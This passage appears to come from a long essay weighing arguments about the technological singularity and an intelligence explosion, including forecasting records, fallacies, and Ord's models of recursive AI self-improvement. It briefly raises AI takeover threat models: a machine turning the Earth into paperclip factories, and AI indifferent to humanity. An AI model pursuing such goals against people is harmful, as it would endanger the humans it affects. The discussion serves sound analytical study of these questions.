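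Hattiangadi's reasoning applies to any technology that doesn't exist yet, not just AI, because nobody can give exact instructions for building one. If she were right, it would be irrational to worry about any future technology. Economists would also have no basis for forecasting growth, since they expect most of it to come from new technology.

Häggström uses nuclear energy as a historical example. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, a letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons might be possible. Nobody could have written instructions for building a bomb at that point, but Roosevelt would have been foolish to ignore the letter for that reason.

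The test shows that the argument fails but not which steps are weak. One is the assumption that people must know which operations a machine will carry out before they can build it. Developers who train a neural network don't know this. They set up a process that searches for operations that work, and nobody could have listed in advance the operations AlphaGo Zero would use to win at Go. Another weak step is the inference from "nobody has shown that this is likely" to "nobody should be concerned". People have good reason to insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

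A weaker form of Hattiangadi's point survives. Someone who predicts superhuman AI by 2030 needs evidence about the route, such as a measured trend in what AI systems can do, because the idea of a self-improving machine doesn't supply a date. Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but no material in which it would work. By 1939 physicists had split uranium and found that it released neutrons, which could split more uranium. A warning about bombs therefore had a much better basis in 1939, although no bomb existed in either year. This version of the point doesn't rule out every future technology, but it also doesn't show that the forecasters lack evidence about the route to superhuman AI. Häggström says that the technical research has some, and Hattiangadi would have to explain what is wrong with it.

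Yudkowsky recommends a similar test for arguments based on Gödel's theorem, which is to ask why they don't rule out human intelligence as well. One of Newport's readers argued in the comments that for any fixed set of axioms, there are statements that no machine can prove or disprove from them, though people can sometimes see whether they are true. The reader concluded that a superintelligent machine that never needs human help is impossible. But people can't settle every mathematical question either. The reader also accepted that machines might make fewer mistakes than people in nearly every field but declined to call this superintelligence, though such machines would matter just as much whatever they were called.

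### Smarter at what?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) complains that technical people picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels. They put a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end, and then find it easy to imagine levels beyond genius. Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

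The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally reasonable formula gives a very different figure. They point out that if minds can't be ordered on one scale, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially.

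They are right that an overall score is arbitrary, but some comparisons don't need one. The table shows scores out of ten for a person and two imaginary machines on three tasks.

| | Writing software | Proving theorems | Folding laundry | Average with equal weights | Average if laundry counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Machine B | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 |

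Whether machine A is smarter than the person depends on how much weight we give laundry. Machine B is better than the person at everything, so it is smarter whatever weights we choose. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an extreme case of machine B, so "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning in the case he was writing about.

Kelly also can't consistently say both that the phrase is meaningless and that superhuman AI is a myth, because a meaningless claim can't be false. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* cites his essay as an unconvincing argument that superhuman AI will never arrive.

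Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines like A, though they don't think machine B is impossible. They call AI a "strange intelligence" and predict that it will combine superhuman abilities with errors that few humans would make. They argue that people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and machine minds work differently. Their account describes recent chatbots well but is less secure as a long-term forecast, since a calculator works nothing like a brain and people can't beat it at any arithmetic.

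A machine that can't fold laundry could still be the best AI researcher in the world, and the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion needs only that ability. Chalmers anticipated this point and restated his argument so that it doesn't rely on a single quantity called intelligence. Like intelligence, an economy's output is a mixture of unlike things, such as haircuts and steel. Economists argue about how to weight them, but economies can still grow. If the output of everything rises tenfold, every index of output rises tenfold too.

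The objection seriously weakens arguments that depend on measuring intelligence numerically, whether by believers or sceptics. Chalmers's figure of 10 per cent per generation and Thorstad's figure of 33 million-fold since 1972 have no definite meaning until someone specifies a scale.

### Does "singularity" mean anything?

Another philosophical objection is a trilemma, an argument that all three possible options are unacceptable. Here the options are that the word "singularity" has a literal meaning, a metaphorical meaning or no meaning.

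Taken literally, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down, as 1/*x* does when *x* is zero. In a simple formula for water going down a drain, the water's speed is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the distance from the centre. This gives an infinite speed at the centre, which only shows that the formula no longer applies there. A literal technological singularity would likewise be an artefact of a formula, so nobody should expect to see one.

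As a metaphor, "singularity" means a huge change driven by technology. Believers cite exponential trends as evidence that such a change is coming, but the same data also fit S-curves, which level off. If the word has no meaning at all, the prediction that a singularity is coming is meaningless too. On this view, people should stop using the concept.

The drain shows what is wrong with the literal option. The water spins faster and faster as it nears the centre, and it can endanger a small insect without ever reaching infinite speed. A formula that breaks down at one point may still be accurate close to it. A defender of the trilemma can reply that someone who gives up the infinity has given up the literal meaning and must defend the metaphor instead. That is fair, but it barely weakens the believer's case, because most careful versions never included an infinity.

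The metaphorical option has a different fault, because a claim must mean something if the evidence fails to settle whether it is true. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but everyone understands the question. So this part of the trilemma is an objection to the case from accelerating trends, and it doesn't apply to Good's argument, which didn't rely on a trend.

As for the third option, "Industrial Revolution" is a metaphor, and historians have never agreed on exactly when it began or what belongs to it, but the term still refers to real changes, such as the building of factories. The trilemma is a good reason to replace "singularity" with a more specific claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* does this in reply to recent criticism by philosophers. It rates the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but defends the claim that recursive self-improvement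 could change AI enough to affect safety within a short time. That claim could be wrong, but it isn't meaningless. Even someone who accepts the whole trilemma can consistently expect superhuman machines.

### From possible to likely

Even if none of these objections shows that superhuman machines are impossible, it doesn't follow that they are likely. Yudkowsky comes close to inferring that they are in his reply to Chollet, where he asks whether a machine that thinks a million times faster than we do really couldn't take over the stock market or build whatever organisms it liked. His questions fairly challenge Chollet's claim to know that it couldn't. But they aren't evidence that it could, because imagining a case doesn't show how probable it is, even when it refutes a claim of impossibility.

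Detailed scenarios make this mistake easier, because each step sounds reasonable. If a scenario needs four steps and each has a 70 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 24 per cent chance. Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic by counting only one route. If two independent routes each have a 24 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 42 per cent.

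An Econlib post on the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky expresses surprise that Hanson took superintelligence so seriously. The post argues that we can imagine someone smart enough to make himself smarter, and then smarter again, but that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. That is true, but like Pinker's remark about jet packs and domed cities, it doesn't answer the believers' arguments.

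Pinker's list is also selective. People imagined flights to the Moon and video calls long before either existed, and a list of such cases would make imagination look like an excellent guide to the future. Finding out how often imagined technologies arrive requires counting both the successes and the failures.

### Things machines cannot do

Critics have often supported the case against superhuman machines with examples of what computers can't do. Chess was a favourite example until IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Kasparov in 1997, and Go lasted about twenty years longer.

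Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

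A sceptic can still object that Claude didn't work alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof also has no version that people can read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So the proof refutes the claim that machines could contribute nothing new to deep mathematics, but not the claim that no machine would solve such a problem alone or explain the solution.

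Changing the test after a machine has passed it is called moving the goalposts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe how this happened with chess, which people had treated as a peak of human intellect until computers mastered it. But changing a test is sometimes justified. People who thought chess required general intelligence learned from Deep Blue that it didn't, since the machine could do nothing else. They were right to stop using chess as a test, provided they admitted their mistake.

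One of Newport's readers wrote that the best models scored no more than 2 per cent early in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's original ARC reasoning test, and had completely solved it by September. Another answered that such benchmarks check knowledge and don't measure raw intelligence. That may be true, but if so, the low scores at the start of the year were no evidence against machine intelligence either.

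Believers move the goalposts when they loosen the definition of the singularity until current events satisfy it. They also err when they infer that machines will soon do everything else from the many supposedly impossible things machines have already done. People remember the predictions of impossibility that failed spectacularly and forget the things machines still can't do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention manual dexterity, which comes easily to people and remains hard for machines. They also warn against judging a system's overall ability from one kind of task, such as dismissing a program because it mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle or assuming that a program that proves a great theorem must be good at other things.

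## Arguments about the people rather than the claim

Many arguments about the singularity are about the people who believe in it or deny it rather than the claim itself. Sceptics say that believers have reinvented the Last Judgement, want to sell shares or have watched too many films. Believers say that their critics are afraid or are protecting an industry. In a McGraw Hill textbook glossary, rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, and trying to discredit a claim by pointing to the speaker's circumstances is a circumstantial ad hominem.

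A roofer who tells you that your roof needs replacing stands to make money, but he may still be right. If you have only his word for it, you would be wise to ask somebody else. His motives stop mattering once he takes you up the ladder and shows you the hole.

Anyone can check the steps in Good's and Chalmers's arguments. But when Sam Altman says that humanity is in the singularity, we largely have to take his word for it, because outsiders can't examine OpenAI's unreleased systems. His interests therefore affect how much we should believe him.

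*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) suggests a test for predictions by people with no relevant expertise. The reader imagines that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If that makes the prediction more or less convincing, the reader was judging the author.

### A religion in disguise

Some Christians expect a "rapture", in which God will take the faithful up to heaven. Critics mock the singularity as the "rapture of the nerds" because some versions of it also include a sudden transformation, minds far superior to ours and an escape from death. Eden notes that many critics view the singularity as a religious idea, and cites essays by Diane Proudfoot and by Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors in the 2013 book he co-edited.

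The comparison can also be a serious argument. The religion scholar Robert Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argues that belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds comes from Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, which pervade Western culture. Geraci and Robinson summarise his case that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrowed the structure of their claims from apocalyptic writings such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. If that is right, people raised on such stories may find a technological version convincing even when the evidence for it is poor. Geraci adds that other approaches are common in Japan. People who looked only at the evidence about computers ought to reach much the same conclusions there as in California.

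This is a good reason not to count the number of believers as evidence, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. A preacher who warned in 1950 of cities destroyed by fire from the sky was drawing on the same old texts, but nuclear weapons that could do this already existed. The comparison also fits Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which people merge with their machines, better than Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which doesn't promise anybody eternal life.

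A more philosophical version of the charge is that believers are fideists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* describes fideism as the view that faith is in some sense independent of reason, or even opposed to it. Critics who make this charge say that neither pure reasoning nor observation supports the belief well enough, so believers must be relying on faith. If the singularity did happen, believers would have been right by luck.

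The charge that belief in the singularity rests on faith is about the quality of the evidence, so it isn't a genetic fallacy. It is fair against anyone who calls the singularity inevitable, and against Good's word "unquestionably". But someone can give an intelligence explosion a 20 per cent chance and explain why without relying on faith. Vinge admitted that the singularity might not happen and gave a range of years outside which he would be surprised to see it arrive. He would have had no reason to do either if his belief didn't depend on evidence.

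### Money on both sides

AI companies spend billions of dollars before they make a profit, and investors are more willing to fund them if they think superintelligence is close. The people who run these companies are also an unusual group, since someone who thought superintelligence was fifty years away would probably have started a different business. So even an honest chief executive is likely to be more optimistic than the evidence warrants.

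Benjamin Todd wrote *The case for AGI by 2030* in 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work. One reader commented that the intelligence of company leaders "can never outweigh the sheer weight of incentives" and recommended listening to outsiders. The reader cited a survey that included superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2081.

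That is sensible advice about whom to trust. But financial interest can't account for the idea itself, because Good published his argument in 1965, when there was hardly an AI industry to invest in.

Believers can make the same charge against skeptics. AI companies could profit from doubt about an intelligence explosion, because governments that took the possibility seriously might impose expensive rules on them. Tobacco companies had a similar motive when they spent decades encouraging doubt about the link between smoking and cancer. According to Eden, an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for their warnings about AI. A think tank's funding is relevant to how much weight its opinion deserves.

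Researchers showed that smoking causes cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers, and the tobacco companies' motives would have proved nothing without that evidence. Walsh and Thorstad likewise set out their reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion in full, so readers can assess those reasons without having to trust either writer. The AI industry is accused both of profiting from predicting superintelligence and of profiting from denying it. Both charges may be true, perhaps even of the same company when it talks to investors and to regulators, so financial motives are a poor guide to which side is right.

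### The film version

Critics often say the singularity comes from science fiction. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls it science fiction's "faith-based initiative" and stresses that Vinge was an acclaimed novelist. He was also a computer scientist, but neither job shows whether his prediction was right.

The complaint has some merit, because films show machines taking over in vivid detail, and people tend to overestimate the probability of events they can picture vividly. Someone who finds a machine takeover plausible may be remembering *The Terminator* rather than weighing evidence. Eden notes that even philosophers and scientists have used films to explain what they mean by the singularity. So the public's fear of AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

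Some critics go further and refute the films. In *The Terminator*, the AI Skynet hates humanity and sends robots to hunt people down. The critics answer that a machine has no reason to develop hatred, and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Eden and nearly all the serious writers he surveyed agree with the premise, but they worry about indifference instead. People hunted the sea mink to extinction without wanting to exterminate it, and road builders destroy anthills without ill will towards ants. In Bostrom's example, programmers give a superintelligent machine the goal of making paperclips, and it begins to turn the Earth into paperclip factories.

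This mistake is a straw man, an attack on a claim that the opponent didn't make. *Part Three* of a University of Minnesota open textbook treats it as a way of missing the point, or answering the wrong question. The argument itself can be good. For example, machines probably won't hate us, but the serious writers never said they would. Eden found that some critics had even attributed film plots to authors who were trying to distance themselves from those plots.

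Refuting Skynet is a worthwhile way to reassure people who have only seen *The Terminator*, but it is a fallacy to claim that doing so answers Good or Bostrom.

### Fear of death

The futurist David Wood thinks that many critics of the Singularity are in denial. His Transpolitica chapter, *Denying the Singularity*, begins by complaining that critics dismiss the whole idea because some enthusiasts announce exact dates or guarantee a happy ending. Wood rightly calls this an error of reasoning. It is an argument from fallacy, because exaggerating an idea doesn't make it false.

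He then suggests that fear is a deeper cause. The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* that people build religions and cultures partly to numb the fear of dying. Wood suggests that the prospect of superintelligence arouses a similar fear, that humanity will die out or cease to matter. Critics who feel this fear would welcome any argument that AI is overhyped or easy to switch off. Some may also hope that the human mind is too special for a machine to match, because they hope it can outlive the body.

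Some people surely do reason this way. But Wood offers no evidence about how many critics do, and he admits that they rarely spell out such thoughts. A critic would struggle to prove that he didn't have them. The theory also fits some leading critics badly. Walsh, for example, expects machines to surpass people, which a frightened person would want to deny.

Sceptics use the same fear to explain the other side, saying that believers dread death and so persuade themselves that technology will save them. If fear of death leads some people to believe in the singularity and others to deny it, we can't tell whether someone is mistaken from the fact that they fear death.

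Wood himself says that the arguments have to be rationally sound. He lists four that appeal to frightened critics: that AI is overhyped, that it resembles earlier technologies, that humanity has survived several singularities already, and that AI will be easy to control. He calls them all flawed. His list leaves out diminishing returns and bottlenecks, which are harder to answer and have little obvious connection with death.

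### Sixty years of predictions

Claims about motives are usually hard to test, but one implies a numerical prediction. If people believe in superintelligence because they fear death, they should expect it to arrive just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly named this idea the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

Armstrong and Sotala checked it against a database of 257 published predictions about AI, which two researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the middle of a range or, where the forecaster gave one, the year by which AI had an even chance. The predictions came from 62 experts and 33 non-experts, such as journalists and amateurs. (Some people may have made more than one.)

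For 55 of the predictions, the researchers could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected death. So the law does not hold in this collection.

The test does not rule out a weaker suspicion, that wishful thinking could make people expect AI too early without making their predicted dates cluster around their deaths. A 40-year-old who hopes to live to 80 would welcome any date in the next forty years, not just the last five. But this suspicion is much harder to test, because people with good reasons to expect AI in twenty years would give the same dates.

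Armstrong and Sotala found better support for another saying, that AI is always about twenty years away. In their data, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent) placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Being an expert didn't seem to help. Expert forecasts made at similar times often differed by fifty years, so at least one forecast in each such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more.

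They also compared 15 predictions that had already failed and found much the same pattern. This comparison is weaker because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, which leaves out most long-range forecasts. MIRI notes that the database is probably also biased because people who thought AI was close were more likely to publish a prediction. Experts who expected it in two hundred years mostly didn't publish one, so the full range of opinion was probably even wider.

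Sotala worked at MIRI, which had collected the data under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. The study gave believers in the singularity reasons to distrust their own predicted dates, though anyone judging it by its origin would have expected it to support them. People generally deserve more trust when they report something inconvenient to themselves.

Armstrong and Sotala also explain why experts do badly at this task. Expert judgement tends to be good when similar problems recur and feedback comes quickly. Nobody had built a human-level AI before, and most forecasters would wait decades to learn whether they were right. It also matters whether the goal needs "grind" (steady work) or "insight" (a new idea). People can estimate how long grind will take, but an insight may come next week or in a century. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,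 which came 14 years later.

### Ten years away, and always will be

The sceptical writer Michael Shermer (2012) joked in *In the Year 9595* that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be". The joke draws on many failed forecasts. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, said that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

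These failures are a good reason to distrust a confident date based only on an expert's feelings, but they don't show that the event will never come. Every forecast of a year before 2035 will have been wrong whether human-level AI arrives in 2035 or never arrives, so we should expect a long list of failed early forecasts in either case. The archive also can't show how often forecasters fail, because it sorts predictions into "falsified" and "open" and has no category for those that came true.

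Vinge's 1993 prediction is harder to grade than Minsky's. He predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023, but he also gave a range of 2005 to 2030. Armstrong mentions "within thirty years" as a phrase that forced him to make a judgement call. Using the last of Vinge's thirty years puts the forecast 30 years ahead, while using the middle of his range puts it only 24 years ahead, within the popular band of 16 to 25 years.

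By December 2026, machines surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work but not at others. People judging Vinge's forecast could reasonably disagree about whether it was right, slightly early or wrong, though it has held up far better than Minsky's. He also predicted that the human era would end shortly after superhuman machines arrived, and their arrival alone wouldn't confirm that.

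### A gold medal at 2.3 per cent

Recent forecasts are easier to grade because they concern specific results within a few years. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to be settled, out of the tournament's 172. Four of the 38 concerned what AI would be able to do. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems achieved.

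| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise proves little, because an event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 cases. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for all four results gives about one in 32,000, but that assumes the results were independent. They weren't, because better language models would raise every score at once, so the four misses are much closer to one large mistake about language models than to four separate mistakes.

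The same tournament shows why it is risky to discount people for being enthusiastic about their own field. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. For 2024, the experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both hydrogen and AI, which made them less accurate about hydrogen but more accurate about AI. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

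### Who was too optimistic?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only by a little. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

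| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

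The largest error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd himself had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and the computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had been one of the few to predict this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Anyone who ignored Schmidt because of his ties to the industry would have missed a good forecast.

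Todd has a stake in this result, because he argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030 and some readers accused him of believing company hype. But he gives figures that others can check, and he reports his own mistakes. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment so far.

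AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering record of the industry. By August 2026 it had settled five prominent forecasts and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one success was the olympiad medal. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and marks each one as a hit or a miss. A forecast that came true two months late would count the same as one that was wrong by fifty years. Todd asks how late the forecasts were, so company leaders can do fairly well on Todd's record even if they do badly on the Ledger's.

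The reader who recommended outside forecasters over company leaders gave a good reason, but the outsiders did worse over these 18 months. An incentive to exaggerate makes someone's word less reliable than it would otherwise be, but not necessarily less reliable than other people's, because they may know less or have biases of their own. When someone has made many forecasts that can now be checked, their record is better evidence than a guess about their motives.

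### From fast progress to runaway growth

These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI always disappoints. They are also a reason to put less trust in slow forecasts from people whose earlier forecasts were too slow. Todd himself was wrong partly because he expected progress, which had sped up in 2024, to fall back halfway to its earlier pace, but it stayed on the faster trend.

A faster trend can still be steady, while runaway growth requires improvement to keep speeding up because AI does more and more of the work. Forecasters could also have been surprised because budgets were bigger than they expected, so their surprise is little evidence of runaway growth. Some of the tests can also no longer show an explosion, since a score of 94 per cent on FrontierMath can rise by only six points.

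The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, predicts runaway growth, with AI taking over programming during 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own organisation's scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. At the 65 per cent pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and the middle of 2029.

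That is a respectable result for such a bold forecast. But the graded predictions cover a period in which people still directed most AI research, and the scenario places the intelligence explosion later. The scenario could have been right about every month of 2025 and still be wrong about 2027 if experiments or shortages of computing power slow AI progress. It could also have been too fast about 2025 but right that an explosion would follow. Testing the prediction of an explosion requires measuring how much AI speeds up its own development, and some current forecasts rest on such measurements.

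The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run forecasting accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI, so short-run accuracy is little help in settling disagreements about the distant future. In the same tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. But neither rule can predict a break in a trend, so their success over three years is no evidence about whether the trend in AI will break.

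## Does each improvement bring the next one sooner?

Sceptics and believers in an intelligence explosion can agree that AI helps to improve AI but disagree about whether each improvement brings the next one sooner. If it does, a modest start can build into runaway growth; otherwise, progress will lose momentum even after an impressive start. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this question with equations, which expose mistakes on both sides and show what researchers would have to measure to answer it.

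### One equation, three kinds of growth

Suppose *A* measures how good AI systems are, for example by how much work they get out of a given amount of computing. Ord begins with an equation that economists often use for growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

The left-hand side is the speed at which *A* rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *r* determines how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. When *r* is 1, an AI that is twice as good improves at twice the speed, and growth is exponential. When *r* is below 1, that AI improves at less than twice the speed, and each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is above 1, that AI improves at more than twice the speed, and growth is hyperbolic.

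Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 30 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.3 | 0.81 times | 4.7 years | after 5.3 years |
| 2 | half | just under 2 years | after 2 years |

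A larger *k* would shorten all the times in the table by the same factor, but it wouldn't change which row describes the growth. Ten times as much money or computing power can make progress much faster without making it explosive.

### Where the exponent comes from

To work out *r*, Ord uses a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

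Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The other two parameters stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- *λ* (lambda) covers duplication. Researchers step on each other's toes, so if *λ* is 0.5, twice as many of them get only 1.41 times as much done.
- *β* (beta) covers difficulty. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so if *β* is 0.8, then by the time *A* has doubled, the same team's yearly percentage gain has shrunk to 57 per cent of what it was.

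With a fixed team of people, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. AI changes this because better AI also means more researchers. Suppose that AI can do all of the research and that *A* measures its efficiency. A company whose AI becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. The number of researchers is then *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the amount of computing, and putting *CA* in place of *L* gives:

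d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

So *r* is 1 + *λ* − *β*, which exceeds 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. Growth therefore accelerates if the extra researchers speed up progress more than the extra difficulty slows it. The table shows the calculation for one doubling of *A* in two cases.

| | *λ* = 0.8, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many AI researchers multiply the growth rate by | 1.74 | 1.41 |
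| Harder ideas multiply it by | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Both together multiply it by | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| The next doubling takes | 81% as long | 123% as long |
| *r* | 1.3 | 0.7 |

In both cases extra researchers add less and less and ideas keep getting harder to find, yet growth explodes in the first case and slows down in the second. So the common sceptical argument that improvement will slow down because returns diminish is invalid. Thorstad's figures on drugs, crops and chips are good evidence that *β* is above zero, but the conclusion follows only if *β* is above *λ*.

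Believers make the opposite mistake when they infer an explosion just because there is a feedback loop. In the right-hand column, AI does all the research and every generation builds a better one, yet progress still slows. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion without comparing *λ* and *β*.

*Lossy self-improvement*, a sceptical essay in the newsletter Interconnects, makes a better argument, based on friction. It predicts more waste and repetition as companies put more AI agents on a problem, and concludes that progress will look "more linear than exponential". Such friction lowers *λ*, and a low enough *λ* rules out an explosion. But in this model, linear growth requires *r* to fall to 0. With *λ* at 0.5, that would require *β* to be 1.5, nearly twice the figure in the slowing case above.

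The derivation also weakens both sides' arguments by treating progress as more researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more effective. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of progress separately, but notes that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research.

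### Growing forever without exploding

In Walsh's example, each gain is half the one before, so the total never passes a fixed limit. The total of Yampolskiy's series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, grows without limit, but more and more slowly. The table follows Yampolskiy's series and assumes each generation of AI takes three months.

| Total gain to pass | Generations needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 2.75 years |
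| 5 | 83 | 21 years |
| 10 | 12,367 | 3,092 years |
| 20 | 272,400,600 | 68 million years |

The series gives no support to an intelligence explosion, because at a fixed generation time it describes growth far slower than a straight line.

### How long each generation takes

The same dwindling gains can produce explosive growth if the generations get shorter. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total will pass any given number within two years.

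The equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r* hides the role of generation time, because it treats improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain went straight back to work. Real developers have to design a system, train it and test it before it can help with the next one. Ord proves what infinite growth requires once the loop runs in steps like these. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

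- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and their finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite total, *A* can't grow without limit, however many generations there are. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains don't, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and *A* has passed every level by then.

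A fixed generation time therefore rules out a mathematical singularity, no matter how large the gains become, so an *r* above 1 in the continuous equation is not enough to guarantee one. Growth can still be faster than any exponential, and Ord thinks an explosion is much more likely to take this form.

He gives two examples showing that the size of the gains matters little to the theorem. In both, the first generation takes a year.

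| | First loop | Second loop |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the *n*th generation | 1/*n* years | 1/*n*^1.01 years |
| What each generation does to *A* | multiplies it by 2^*A* | adds 1/*n* |
| Infinity | never | after about 101 years |

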